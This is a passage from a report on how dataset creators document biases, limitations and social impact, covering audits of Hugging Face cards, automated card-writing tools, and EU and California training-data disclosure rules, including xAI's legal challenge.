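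This figure is a share of words in 100 cards, but people often misquote it. Yang and colleagues themselves restate it in their discussion as the share of cards that have the section, and Arda and colleagues repeat it as a completion rate of less than 2%. The share of cards with anything in the section is 8%, according to a table in the appendix of Yang and colleagues' paper.

Hugging Face's template puts "More Information Needed" under each heading, and Yang and colleagues do not state whether their program counted those words as content. Their figures are also hard to reconcile. In one table, 29% of all cards adhere to the template, which the paper defines as completing all five sections, yet only 8% had content under "Considerations". Either the 29% includes cards with placeholder text or it measures something else.

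Human readers provide a better check than an automated count of headings. For *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (Lang Oreamuno, Khan and colleagues, 2023), two authors read 321 cards, randomly sampled from the 1,925 non-empty ones on Hugging Face on 4 July 2022. They judged whether the text under each heading matched the heading, and their agreement was high (0.91, where 1 is perfect). Every card in the sample had all the main headings, so a program that counted headings would have rated them all complete, but only 9% of the "Considerations" sections had any content.

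In both studies, therefore, roughly one card in twelve had text under this heading. Fewer than a third of all datasets on the site had a card with text, so only about 2.5% had anything under this heading.

Lang Oreamuno and colleagues also found that many cards lacked more basic information. 12% of cards described the annotators, 18% identified who produced the source material, and 41% gave licensing information. Unlike Yang's team, they found no significant difference between the more and less popular halves of their sample. Both results can be true, because the 100 most downloaded datasets are too few to change the average for half the site.

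### What authors write under the headings

Authors who fill in the section usually write a paragraph, averaging 98 words. To find out what these paragraphs cover, Yang and colleagues used a program that groups words that tend to occur together, then named the groups themselves. Each heading produced two main topics:

| Heading | Main topics | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Social impact | Benefits to research; social and political background | A new Spanish resource may help other researchers |
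| Biases | Under-represented groups; the way the creators collected or labelled the data | Choosing posts by keyword restricts what the dataset covers |
| Other limitations | Data quality; side effects of processing | Altering the data sometimes creates false versions of real people |

Some of the quoted statements would help a user. One card for a speech dataset reported that women made up less than half of the speakers in most languages, which gives the direction of the imbalance and a rough idea of its size. The warning in another card, that the social biases of the period "might be encountered in this dataset", gives neither. The team did not count how many statements of each kind there were.

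Five doctoral students also rated 150 cards on seven aspects, each from 0 to 5. Descriptions of the dataset scored highest, at 2.92, and guidance on using the data scored lowest, at 1.14. None of the seven aspects was specifically about bias or social impact, so a card could have scored well while omitting both.

Some creators added a section, not in the template, that explains how to download and use the data. The paper gives two figures for how many cards have this section, 33.2% in one place and 567 of 7,433 (7.6%) in another. To estimate the section's effect on popularity, the team trained a language model to predict a dataset's popularity from its card, on a scale from 0 for the least downloaded dataset of its month to 1 for the most. When the team deleted the usage sections from the 567 cards, the average prediction fell from 0.392 to 0.373.

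The fall is about two places in a hundred in a predicted ranking, not a 1.85% fall in downloads, as Yang and colleagues describe it. Nobody removed the usage section from a real dataset. The model may just have learned that popular datasets have longer cards, in which case deleting any other text might have had the same effect. The team suggests a randomised trial, which would provide much better evidence.

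### Popular datasets on four sites

Hugging Face is unusual in offering a template with a heading for biases. Rondina and colleagues compared it with Kaggle, OpenML and the UC Irvine Machine Learning Repository. They took 25 popular datasets from each of the four sites and recorded whether the web page hosting the data contained each of about 40 pieces of information. The preprint dates from 2025, but the study appeared in conference proceedings in 2023 and describes even older web pages.

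Most pages covered past uses (95%) and recommended uses (62%), but only 2% covered uses to avoid. Three of the 100 pages mentioned biases or potentially offensive content, all three on Hugging Face. One page mentioned an ethical review, and none analysed how the dataset might affect the people in it. This omission matters most for the 38 datasets that contained data about people, only two of which had any information on consent.

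These are low figures for some of the best-known datasets in the field. They may understate what the creators disclosed, because the team did not follow links to papers. But a "yes" required only that the information was present, however vague.

### How collection methods affect disclosure

Hutiri and colleagues searched more widely and applied a more lenient standard. They examined 114 datasets containing human voices, most of which had more than ten citations by August 2024. They accepted evidence from papers, datasheets, websites and blog posts. They grouped their questions into categories such as consent, privacy and representation, and a dataset passed a category if its documents contained an answer to at least one of the questions. The consent category had nine questions, so a single statement that speakers had agreed to take part would have been enough to pass.

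Even under this rule, licensing and ownership was the only ethical category that more than half the datasets passed, and naming a licence was sufficient. The results for the other categories depended on how the creators obtained the recordings:

- Direct collection, from people the researchers knew: more than half the datasets covered representation, and a few reported an independent ethics review.
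- Crowdsourcing, from mostly anonymous workers or volunteers: just under half covered representation, and just over half mentioned whether people received payment.
- Scraping from the web: the documents contained almost nothing on any ethical category except licensing.
- Derivation from an existing dataset: privacy and consent were largely missing.

How creators collect their data affects both what they know and what they disclose. Researchers who record people in a laboratory have to recruit them and usually ask for their consent, so they have something to report, whereas someone who downloads videos from YouTube never meets the speakers.

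Creators mostly collected the smallest datasets, of up to 10 hours, directly from people, while scraping dominated above 1,000 hours. The largest datasets therefore tend to have the least information about the people in them. Common Voice is an exception, since volunteers recorded its more than 30,000 hours. But finding that many volunteers takes time, and many developers may not want to wait.

### Whether practice has improved

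The most recent large count covers papers instead of cards. In January 2026, Arda and colleagues used a language model to extract information from 602 papers that introduced datasets, mostly ones popular on Hugging Face. Of the 102 papers for which people checked the results, 74% discussed biases, 66% social impact and 30% personal or sensitive information. In the 500 unchecked papers, the model found such statements in 49%, 42% and 26%. Nearly every paper described intended uses.

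| Date of data | What the team examined | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | 321 non-empty Hugging Face cards (Lang Oreamuno and colleagues) | Readers found some content in the section on impact, biases and limitations | 9% |
| March 2023 | 7,433 non-empty Hugging Face cards (Yang and colleagues) | A program found text in the same section | 8% |
| Before the 2023 publication | Web pages of 100 popular datasets (Rondina and colleagues) | Any mention of biases or offensive content | 3% |
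| 2024–25 | All documents for 114 voice datasets (Hutiri and colleagues) | An answer to any one question on representation | Under half |
| January 2026 | 602 dataset papers (Arda and colleagues) | Any statement about biases in the paper | 74% of checked papers, 49% of the rest |

The higher figures at the bottom of the table do not show that practice improved. A paper has more room than a card, and researchers writing one expect reviewers to ask about limitations. The 2026 sample also favours popular datasets, while the two Hugging Face studies covered cards of every kind.

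The two card studies, which used the most similar samples, found little change. Between July 2022 and March 2023, the share of datasets with a non-empty card went from 28.5% to 30.9%, and the share of those cards with content under "Considerations" went from 9% to 8%, well within the margin of error. The number of cards nearly quadrupled over those eight months, so creators were documenting many more datasets but still rarely covered the topics under "Considerations".

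That pattern seems to have lasted. In *AdaQE-CG*, Zhang, Sattari and colleagues (2026) analysed 6,481 cards, collected in August 2025, for datasets with an associated paper. Technical details still made up most of the content, and the cards contained little on privacy, legal and ethical matters, or limitations, whether the data was text, images, audio or mixed media. They used a language model to sort the text into fields and published no percentages that can be compared with the earlier ones. In a 2026 audit, Onuoha likewise found that most language slices lacked a figure for annotator agreement.

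Many creators evidently discuss biases in the paper but not on the card, the page where people download the data. They could improve the card in a few minutes by copying a paragraph from the paper.

### Why creators leave sections blank

Researchers know more about which sections are left blank than about why. The usual explanations are that dataset creators lack time or knowledge, find the sections difficult to write, have little incentive to write them, or fear blame.

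Lack of time is certainly part of why disclosures are missing. Arda and colleagues cite a survey in which 16% of authors with dataset papers accepted at NeurIPS in 2025 reported trouble with their submission, mostly because of rules on hosting the data or difficulty producing the Croissant file. But lack of time alone would lead creators to neglect every section about equally. In the sample that Lang Oreamuno and colleagues read, about two-thirds of the sections on structure had content, compared with 9% of those on impact, biases and limitations.

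In 2022 Hugging Face studied how people write model cards, the equivalent documents for models, and Yang and colleagues report that participants found the limitations section the most challenging. The Kenyan dataset shows why. A program can count the comments in each language in seconds, but to find 400 harmless comments in each language, the second panel would have to read about 890 comments if nine in ten were harmless. At 30 seconds per comment, each reader would need more than seven hours, and the creators would first have to find and pay the readers.

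Some sections are blank because the person filling them in doesn't know the answer. Creators know how they obtained their data, and it is rarely hard to describe, yet only 17% of the sections on a dataset's creation had content. Many uploaders are not the creators, and the template even ends with a line thanking the person who added the dataset to the site. Someone who uploads a ten-year-old collection from another university may not know who labelled it.

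Dataset creators have little incentive to write disclosures because they get little credit for the work and other people get most of the benefit. Organisations may have more staff and care more about their reputation. In Yang's data, dataset cards from universities and research laboratories averaged 427 words, and those from individual students and academics averaged 180. This comparison is only suggestive, because laboratories may also publish larger datasets that need more explanation.

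Fear of blame is the hardest reason to measure. In Reuel's interviews, people at organisations that develop models described leaving out facts that would make them look bad. The audits found that dataset creators wrote freely about file formats and said nothing about bias, which could be because they feared blame or because they found bias a difficult subject.

Facts that are easy to know but embarrassing to admit could help separate the two explanations. Creators know whether they paid their workers, for example, but nearly half the crowdsourced voice datasets did not mention pay. Some creators may have been ashamed of the rate, and others may never have thought anyone would ask. Researchers could ask creators privately and compare their answers with the published documents.

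Disclosures are missing for different reasons, so no single remedy will fix them all. A better form helps creators who didn't think of the question, a rule gives them a reason to answer, and software saves them time, but none of these will reassure a creator who expects a lawsuit.

### Templates and required fields

Dataset pages usually include a piece of information when the hosting site has a fixed field for it. Rondina and colleagues found licence information for every dataset they checked on OpenML and UC Irvine, which have a field for it, but for only 48% of those on Hugging Face. Kaggle and OpenML showed summary statistics for every dataset, and Hugging Face showed them for none.

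Offering fixed choices can also get uploaders to disclose facts about people. On Hugging Face, 44% of the datasets had some information about who cleaned or labelled the data, largely because the site lets uploaders select a tag for it. None of the datasets on the other three sites had this information. But a tag such as "crowdsourced" leaves out where the workers lived, the most important fact about the Kenyan annotators.

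Open-ended headings in a template have a weaker effect. Yang and colleagues ran their program on datasets hosted on GitHub, a code-sharing site with no standard dataset card. Only 2% of the GitHub documents had content on impact, biases and limitations, compared with 8% on Hugging Face. Hugging Face's template may explain some of that difference, but the two sites also host different kinds of dataset. Lang Oreamuno and colleagues found a similar contrast within Hugging Face. Its model cards did not come with fixed headings, and only one of the 378 they read had a section on ethical considerations.

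A heading reminds people of a topic, but more than nine in ten still leave the section under it blank, and other users seldom fill it in.

Hosting sites could improve their forms by splitting "Discussion of Biases" into short-answer questions, such as how many people labelled each item, where they lived, and whether anyone compared error rates between groups. The forms should accept "Nobody checked" as an answer, because it takes a few seconds to write and gives users some information. Sites could then display that answer differently from an empty field, and leave placeholders out of any measure of completeness.

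If such fields were compulsory, someone who wants to share a file quickly might type nonsense to get past the form, or go to another site. A reasonable compromise would be to let anyone upload a dataset but mark it clearly as undocumented until the uploader answers the questions. The site could also focus its reminders on the most popular datasets, since 82 of them accounted for 80% of downloads in 2023.

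### Conference rules

Conferences can demand more than hosting sites can because authors badly want their papers accepted. Arda and colleagues cite an analysis of NeurIPS dataset papers that found only 40% addressed ethical concerns. Under the 2026 metadata rule, the share with at least some text should approach 100%.

Most authors stopped writing general impact statements once NeurIPS no longer required them, which supports that prediction. This history also suggests that many entries will be boilerplate, especially if the software check accepts any text, so reviewers will have to ask for specific figures.

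The rule is likely to have the most effect on disclosures about personal and sensitive information, a topic that fewer than a third of the dataset papers in Arda's sample covered. Creators can often answer questions about it by looking at their own data. A question about bias may require a new study, and authors who first read the form a week before the deadline won't have time for one. NeurIPS could help by publishing next year's questions early enough for people to plan their data collection around them.

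Conference rules also reach few datasets. If the major conferences together covered 1,000 new datasets a year, that would be under 0.3% of the number users added to Hugging Face in 2025. The rules can have more influence than that share implies, because well-known papers often introduce the datasets that other people go on to use. But a rule for new submissions doesn't cover older, popular datasets such as Adult and COMPAS unless conferences also ask authors to document the existing datasets they use.

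### Cards written by software

Writing disclosures automatically is attractive because so many datasets lack them. The best system that Arda and colleagues tested gave the whole paper to Claude Sonnet 4.6 in one request and cost about 13 cents a paper. Users upload roughly 32,000 datasets to Hugging Face in a month. If each had a paper, processing them all would cost about $4,000.

Quality varied by field. On a scale from 0 to 1, the system averaged 0.98 for intended uses and 0.87 for limitations, but 0.70 for social impact, 0.66 for biases and 0.53 for sensitive information. Another language model assigned most of these scores. When people checked a sample of its judgements, they agreed with 71.5%, and where they disagreed, the model was usually more lenient.

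A low score can mean that the system missed a statement or that it invented one. In the 102 papers that people checked, 36% of the responsible-AI fields had no answer. Arda and colleagues found that systems tended to fill such fields anyway. A more cautious design deleted long answers unless it could find a supporting quotation in the paper. It left 14.8% of the documented responsible-AI fields empty, compared with 2.4% for the simple design.

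The cautious design is probably better for a bias disclosure. A creator who reviews the draft will see an empty field and can fill it, but is much more likely to overlook a fluent sentence about annotators. If that sentence is wrong, users will take it for the creator's own statement.

Some systems also borrow answers from other datasets. Zhang and colleagues' system first searches the paper and the Hugging Face page, refining its query after each round until further searches add little information. If a field is still empty, it finds up to ten similar datasets with fuller cards and writes an answer based on theirs. It is designed to infer intended uses, limitations and ethical considerations this way, but not to copy facts that belong to a single dataset, such as contact details.

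In the team's tests, two language models rated the system's dataset cards at 4.47 and 4.48 out of 5, and both rated human-annotated cards at 4.31. Two groups of students instead rated the human-annotated cards higher, at 3.59 and 3.70, compared with 3.34 and 2.74 for the system's cards. One of the two models had also written the system's cards. The claim that the system surpasses human work on dataset cards therefore rests on the models' ratings, which are less convincing than the students'.

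In a sample model card, the system filled the licence field with "MIT", a common permissive licence, and marked the entry as coming from similar models' cards. The entry may be correct, but other developers' licences are not evidence of this developer's terms. A company that relied on it could unknowingly violate the model's actual licence.

In *MetaGAI* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), the same research group tested ten models on a harder comparison. Each model wrote a card from a paper alone, and the team compared it with a reference card that combined the paper, its code repository and its Hugging Face page. On average, the models covered more than 70% of the expected content on topics that papers describe at length, such as a model's performance, but less than half on ethics and maintenance.

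Agreement between models does not guarantee that they are correct. When three models drafted text for the reference cards, their drafts were especially similar on ethical considerations. Zhang and colleagues attribute this mainly to a shortage of evidence in the sources. They recommend treating every generated card as a draft for people to check.

### Facts that nobody recorded

Whether a language model can fill a gap depends on where the answer is.

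| Question about the Kenyan comments | Where the answer is | What software can do |
|---|---|---|
| How many comments are in Swahili? | In the data | Count them, with a measured error rate |
| How did the creators define "abusive"? | In the annotators' instructions | Copy the definition and cite the document |
| Where do the annotators live? | In the creators' payment records or memory | Ask the creators |
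| How much real abuse did the annotators miss? | Nowhere, because nobody has checked | Help choose comments for a new panel to read |
| Did the commenters consent to this use? | Nowhere, if nobody asked them | State that there is no record of consent |

Software can therefore produce some new facts from evidence in the comments. A model could search them for slurs or estimate how many favour each candidate, provided that people check a sample and the creators publish the error rates. But the file contains no evidence of where the annotators lived, so any answer a model gives about that is a guess.

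Most datasets like this probably have annotators from a few large cities, and a system given ten similar cards might write that the labels "may reflect urban speakers' views". That guess would be roughly right about the Kenyan dataset, but the system would have been just as likely to make it if the creators had hired annotators from all over the country. The company in Mombasa therefore learns nothing from it about this particular dataset.

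Guesses about missing facts can be useful as questions for the dataset's creators. A system that finds dialect problems in several similar datasets could ask whether anyone compared the Swahili and English labels. If the creators answer "no", the card should record that answer and its date. Other facts become harder to recover over time. Twelve annotators are easy to reach in the month they finish the work, but five years later the creators may have lost the payment records and forgotten who came from Nairobi.

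## What the law requires developers to disclose

A legal duty could make developers record facts like these while somebody still remembers them, but the main laws on training data so far require little of this for bias. The EU and California require developers to publish summaries of their training data, but the summaries need not mention bias. The EU will also require providers of high-risk systems (the organisations that put them on the market) to look for bias in their data, starting in December 2027 at the earliest. Providers can keep most of what they find private.

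| | EU public summary | EU high-risk duties | California's AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Providers of general-purpose models | Providers of high-risk systems | Developers of generative AI offered to Californians |
| Start date | August 2025, or August 2027 for older models | December 2027 or August 2028 | January 2026 |
| Who sees the result | Everyone | Mainly regulators | Everyone |
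| Representativeness | Languages, and some regional or demographic facts | Data must be "sufficiently representative" | Nothing |
| Bias | Nothing | Providers must look for it and reduce it | Nothing |
| Sensitive content | Measures against illegal content, and some mention of personal data | The original purpose of collecting any personal data | Whether the data include personal information |
| Social effects | Nothing | Biases that could endanger people, harm their rights or lead to illegal discrimination | Nothing |

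These duties apply to the developers of models and systems, so the creators of the Kenyan comment dataset would not have to disclose anything unless they also released a model. The company in Mombasa probably wouldn't have to either, because its software sorts comments instead of generating text, and its users are in Kenya. China's standard applies to data from open datasets, but it mainly covers what companies should remove.

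### The EU's public summary

General-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots, can perform many different tasks. Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires anyone who offers such a model in the EU to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of its training content, even if the model is open source. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the form for this summary. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to fine non-compliant providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

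| Part of the template | What the provider gives | Language, region or demography |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1–1.2 Provider and model | Names, contact details, release date and any earlier model it builds on | No |
| 1.3 Overall data | Kinds of content, size within one of three ranges, latest collection date | Languages, "focusing in particular on EU official languages"; regional or demographic features if readily available |
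| 2.1 Public datasets | Name and link for each large one, and a general description of the rest | Possibly language, for the unnamed ones |
| 2.2 Private datasets | For licensed data, only the medium, such as text or video; for other data, names if publicly known, or else a description | Language, for the unnamed ones |
| 2.3 Crawled websites | Crawler names and behaviour, dates, kinds of site, and the top 10% of domain names by amount of content (fewer for small firms) | Geographical, linguistic or demographic characteristics |
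| 2.4 User data | Whether the provider trained on it, and which services it came from | No |
| 2.5 Synthetic data | Which models generated it | No |
| 2.6 Other sources | A description, for example of data that the provider paid people to label | No |
| 3.1 Copyright | How the provider respects owners who opt out | No |
| 3.2 Illegal content | A general description of how the provider avoids or removes it | No |

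The template therefore covers language, region and demography, but a provider can answer without giving any numbers. For example, the provider could truthfully list Swahili whether the language made up a tenth of the text or a millionth. The total size is little help, because the middle range for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). Nobody could calculate a representation ratio from these answers.

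The field on crawled websites is the most demanding because it calls for a "comprehensive description" of the content. But it covers only pages that the provider or its contractors collected. A provider that gets the same pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, can name the archive under public datasets without listing any domains.

Small datasets can also go unnamed. A public dataset counts as large if it exceeds 3% of all the public training data in its medium. At 50 tokens each, the 20,000 Kenyan comments would total a million tokens. If a provider trained on a trillion tokens of public text, the threshold would be 30 billion, and the Kenyan dataset would be 30,000 times too small. The provider could describe it with a phrase such as "social media comments in several languages", without mentioning the election or the annotators.

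The summary has no field for the annotators' backgrounds, errors in the labels, unsuitable uses or effects on society. In its notice, the Commission puts copyright owners first among the people the summary should help. It also hopes that companies building products on a model will use the summary to judge how diverse the data are, and then guard against discrimination. The domain list is better suited to helping copyright owners. A newspaper can check the list for its own website, but the list would not show Swahili speakers whether a filter had removed their harmless comments.

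### Bias checks for high-risk systems

The AI Act's rules on high-risk systems cover uses such as hiring. Article 10, as reproduced by the German data-protection consultancy DATUREX, requires providers to examine their data for biases likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. They must take "appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate" any they find. They must also identify gaps in the data that prevent them from complying, and work out how to fill them.

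The data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the intended purpose, according to the text Davenport quotes in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act* (2025). This wording doesn't specify whether each group's share of the data should match its share of the population or whether each group only needs enough cases. A recital in the Act's explanatory introduction, quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, does identify the target population, calling for data with appropriate statistical properties for the people or groups on whom providers intend the system to be used.

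Suppose a recruitment company in Lyon wanted to use the Kenyan comments to train software that screens job applicants' social media posts for abuse. It would have to deal with the labels' bias against harmless Swahili comments. It would also have to explain how comments on Kenyan websites could represent people applying for jobs in France, which would be difficult.

Checking for bias against an ethnic group may require data on who belongs to it, and the GDPR restricts the use of such data. A new Article 4a of the AI Act (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) lets providers of high-risk systems "exceptionally" process this kind of data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, with safeguards. The company in Lyon might therefore be able to use data on applicants' ethnicity to test its software for bias, but it would still have to obtain that data.

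Job applicants would probably never see the results. Annex IV of the Act lists what goes into a provider's technical file, including datasheets on the origin, main characteristics and labelling of the training data. Regulators can demand the file, but the provider need not publish it. An applicant who lost an interview over a harmless post in Swahili would benefit only if the company fixed the problem or a regulator found it.

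Nobody has to comply with these rules yet, because the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect in July 2026, postponed them. According to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), they will apply to stand-alone systems such as hiring software from 2 December 2027, and to AI inside products already covered by EU safety law from 2 August 2028.

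### Grades for the public summaries

The public summaries can already be compared. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) breaks the template into 242 metrics, each covering one piece of information, such as the provider's name or its contact details. A grader gives 1 for a sufficient answer, 0.5 for a partial one and 0 for a missing or useless one, and important questions carry more weight.

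The checks produce a transparency grade, which combines clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness, and a usefulness grade, which combines accessibility and comprehension. Optional fields count as if they were compulsory, to reward providers that volunteer more. The score excludes fields that don't apply, so a developer that used no synthetic data isn't marked down for skipping the questions about it.

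When Blankvoort and colleagues first looked, in January 2026, they found only four summaries, plus a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4 that did not call itself one. They graded all five:

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% (A) | 97.1% (A+) |
| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash, a Polish open project | 88.0% (B+) | 71.1% (C+) |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% (B+) | 94.7% (A) |
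| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 82.5% (B+) | 86.0% (B+) |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% (D) | 24.5% (F) |

A high grade does not always mean that readers learn much about the data. Bria scored 100% for transparency in all six parts of the assessment that deal with data sources and processing, but it trained only on licensed data, and the template requires very little information about such data. The best and worst summaries, Apertus and Phi-4, scored similarly on the part that includes languages and demography (74.6% and 70.6%). That part also covers basics such as the developer's name, so the scores don't measure how well either summary described the people in its data.

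In its summary for Bielik, SpeakLeash used an optional field to report that the data drew on Polish and EU legal and administrative sources. It also reported that the data included Wikipedia pages in Silesian and Kashubian, two regional languages of Poland. A Kashubian speaker could learn from this that the model was trained on some Kashubian text, but not how much.

Small differences between grades mean little. One person scored each summary and a second checked the work with the first, so their complete agreement is not strong evidence that other graders would agree. According to the paper, the transparency totals are plain averages of the section scores, but the published totals are one to six points lower than those averages. Blankvoort and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet tested the framework with copyright owners, regulators or other likely readers.

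The team now publishes its grades on a website, AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*. By early December 2026, the site listed 80 summaries, 16 of them not yet graded, and 46 models that appeared to need a summary but had none. Four months earlier, the lab had counted 39 summaries and 20 missing ones in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). Both numbers have roughly doubled, so the share of missing summaries has barely changed, from about a third in August to slightly more in December. These shares are approximate, because one summary can cover several models and the lab calls its list of missing ones preliminary.

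Small and open developers have much better grades than the largest firms:

| Developer | Summaries graded | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleias | 2 | A to A+ | A+ |
| Swiss AI Initiative | 2 | B+ to A | A+ |
| OpenLLM France | 2 | A | B+ to A+ |
| Hugging Face | 1 | B+ | B+ |
| Google | 2 | C+ | C |
| OpenAI | 6 | C+ | D+ |
| Anthropic | 8 | C to C+ | D+ |
| Meta | 3 | C | D+ |
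| Microsoft | 8 | D to C+ | F to C |

All thirteen summaries that earned at least a B+ for transparency came from smaller companies, open projects or public bodies. Among the largest firms, NVIDIA did best, with a B for one family of models.

The largest firms have far more lawyers and engineers, so lack of staff cannot explain the gap. Some of the small developers set out to be open about their data, so they have little to lose by publishing a detailed summary. Large firms may have more to lose. The AI Accountability Lab noted in August that the summaries included none of the data sources then at issue in lawsuits over AI training.

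Some of the low grades reflect vague wording. The lab criticised Anthropic for writing that "some data was collected up to" a certain date, and Microsoft for writing that it "may use" a method to filter illegal content. Most providers named Common Crawl without giving the version, so readers could not tell which web pages were included. No provider listed the websites it had crawled. xAI's summary for its chatbot Grok did not mention removing child sexual abuse material, even in the section on illegal content.

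These omissions matter, but a C doesn't necessarily mean that a summary breaks the law, partly because the graders count optional fields. The grades also don't directly measure bias disclosure. The metrics follow the template, so a developer could earn an A+ without mentioning any biases, and would get no credit for describing its model's biases in a separate document.

### California's twelve categories

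California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their training data on their websites. It covers systems released since January 2022, including free ones, with exceptions for certain security, aviation and defence systems. The law's twelve categories, as Popular AI describes them in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026), fall into four groups:

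- Origin: the sources or owners of the datasets, whether the developer bought or licensed them, and whether they contain material under copyright or other intellectual property rights.
- Content: the number of data points, their types, whether they include personal information, and whether they include aggregate information about consumers.
- Use: how the data serve the system's purpose, whether and why the developer cleaned or processed them, and whether it used synthetic data.
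- Dates: when the developer collected the data and when it first used them.

None of these requirements covers which groups the data represent or how accurate the labels are. A chatbot developer that trained on the Kenyan comments could report that its data include personal information without mentioning that the comments reveal political opinions. A developer that had cleaned its data with C4's word list could report that it removed offensive pages but omit that the list also removed harmless ones. The law "does not require reporting on bias or anti-bias measures", as Sokhansanj (2026) notes in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*.

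AB 2013 sets no penalties of its own, so California would probably have to enforce it through its general law on unfair competition. It is also unclear how much detail the required summary of training data needs. OpenAI's summary covers all its systems together and groups their data into broad categories, such as public material, data from partners and information from users.

### xAI's challenge

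xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued California on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. It argues that its choice of training data is a trade secret and that forced publication would take its property without compensation, in breach of the Fifth Amendment. It also argues that the law is too vague, and that it breaches the First Amendment's protection of free speech by compelling the company to speak.

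xAI's trade-secret claim depends on how much the law requires. Sokhansanj points out that OpenAI and Anthropic posted general summaries without apparent difficulty, so if California accepts those, xAI would have to show why a similar one would hurt it more. It helps xAI that the law also covers models built before it existed, when developers may have expected to keep such facts secret. California replies that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to publish. The law is easier to defend if it requires less disclosure, but readers then learn less from it.

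The speech claim depends on how strictly the courts examine the law. xAI wants strict scrutiny, under which California would have to show a compelling interest and a rule closely fitted to it. Under the most lenient test, the state can generally require businesses to disclose information that is "purely factual and non-controversial". In a brief reported in MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026), California calls the summaries "classic commercial speech" that helps people choose between products. xAI dismisses that interest as "consumer curiosity".

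On 4 March 2026 District Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. He applied an intermediate test and found that xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning but not that it was likely to win, according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026). xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, heard the case on 18 November. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. As of 28 November the court had not ruled, and the law remained in force. The appeal concerns only whether to suspend the law for now, so a ruling may leave the constitutional questions open.

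Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that some legal experts worry a broad ruling for the company, now called SpaceXAI, would threaten AI transparency rules in California, New York and Illinois. Supporters of the law told Transformer that such a ruling was unlikely, but they were campaigning on one side of the case.

A law that required bias disclosure might be harder to defend than AB 2013. xAI has already suggested that AB 2013 is controversial because worries about bias helped to motivate it, and Sokhansanj answers that the law requires disclosure only of sources and technical characteristics. A future law could lower the risk by requiring developers to report facts, an approach similar to that of Gebru's team, which left the word "bias" out of its datasheet. For example, "Ten of the twelve annotators live in Nairobi" is a factual statement, but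 a company could object to a legal duty to call its own labels unfair.

### Trade secrets, copyright owners and affected groups

Developers have a reasonable case for keeping some details private. xAI says that even a partial list of its sources could show rivals which data to collect. The European Commission accepted part of this argument, and its template does not require providers to reveal the exact mix of their data.

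Supporters of disclosure answer that the public cannot judge products it knows almost nothing about. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, argues in a brief summarised in its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) that transparency laws help people make informed decisions as consumers and citizens. The Open Markets Institute, which joined a brief on the same side, adds that basic facts about training data can help identify copyright problems and bias.

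Copyright owners and people harmed by bias need different facts. An illustrator may need a list of sources to find out whether a company copied a particular drawing. Speakers of a dialect need to know how often labels or filters mark their harmless text as abusive. A developer could publish that error rate without naming any website, so the trade-secret objection is weaker for many bias disclosures than for lists of sources. But a detailed breakdown by language could still reveal a company's plans for new markets.

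Developers could also give secret details to regulators and publish the rest. Sokhansanj describes a different California law, SB 53, that lets companies remove trade secrets from their public disclosures. This protects companies, but outsiders have to trust the regulator to notice problems. A regulator may not know, for example, that a word banned in English is harmless in Swahili.

Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, doubts that longer lists of contents would bring much accountability. A list shows what a developer included, but little about why or how anyone could contest the choice. For example, companies do not explain how their crawlers select pages, and earlier research suggests that this selection can favour older, well-linked institutional websites in English. Orr adds that dataset documentation tends to make a messy series of decisions look orderly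 after the fact, and that current disclosures give no way to compare effects on different populations.

Describing the Kenyan dataset as "20,000 comments in English and Swahili" would satisfy most of the legal requirements, but it would not reveal that the creators hired annotators mainly in Nairobi, or whether they did so to save money or because they never thought about the coast. The reason matters to anyone trying to change the decision, because more funding would solve a budget problem, while having someone from Mombasa on the team might have prevented an oversight.

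But reasons are harder to check than facts, and a company can invent a good reason later. Speakers of coastal slang could use the measured gap between the two languages to demand new labels, even without knowing what caused it. A stronger law would put the measurement first and also require a dated record of the main decisions. The EU's rules for high-risk systems come closest, because Article 10 also requires providers to state their assumptions about what the data are meant to measure and represent. The recruitment company in Lyon would have to record why it believed that the annotators' labels measured abuse, but job applicants have no general right to read that record.

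## Whether disclosures are read and change decisions

Suppose the creators of the Kenyan comment dataset had published the 10-point gap between its Swahili and English labels. Someone at the company in Mombasa would still have to open the document, understand the figure, see why it matters for the company's plans and persuade colleagues to change them. Even then, the change might not help. These are five separate outcomes, and a study that finds one of them hasn't shown that the next one follows.

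| Outcome | What it would mean in Mombasa | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | Someone opens the disclosure before training the software | Page logs, or watching people work |
| Understanding | That person can estimate how many harmless comments the software will flag in each language | Questions with right answers |
| Noticing a problem | The person connects the gap to the plan to delete flagged comments automatically | Remarks that nobody prompted |
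| Choosing differently | The company has the Swahili comments relabelled, or hires reviewers who know the slang | Decisions made with and without the disclosure |
| Causing less harm | Fewer harmless Swahili comments disappear | Counts of wrongful deletions |

Most of the research stops at noticing, and much of it concerns models instead of datasets.

### An experiment with engineers

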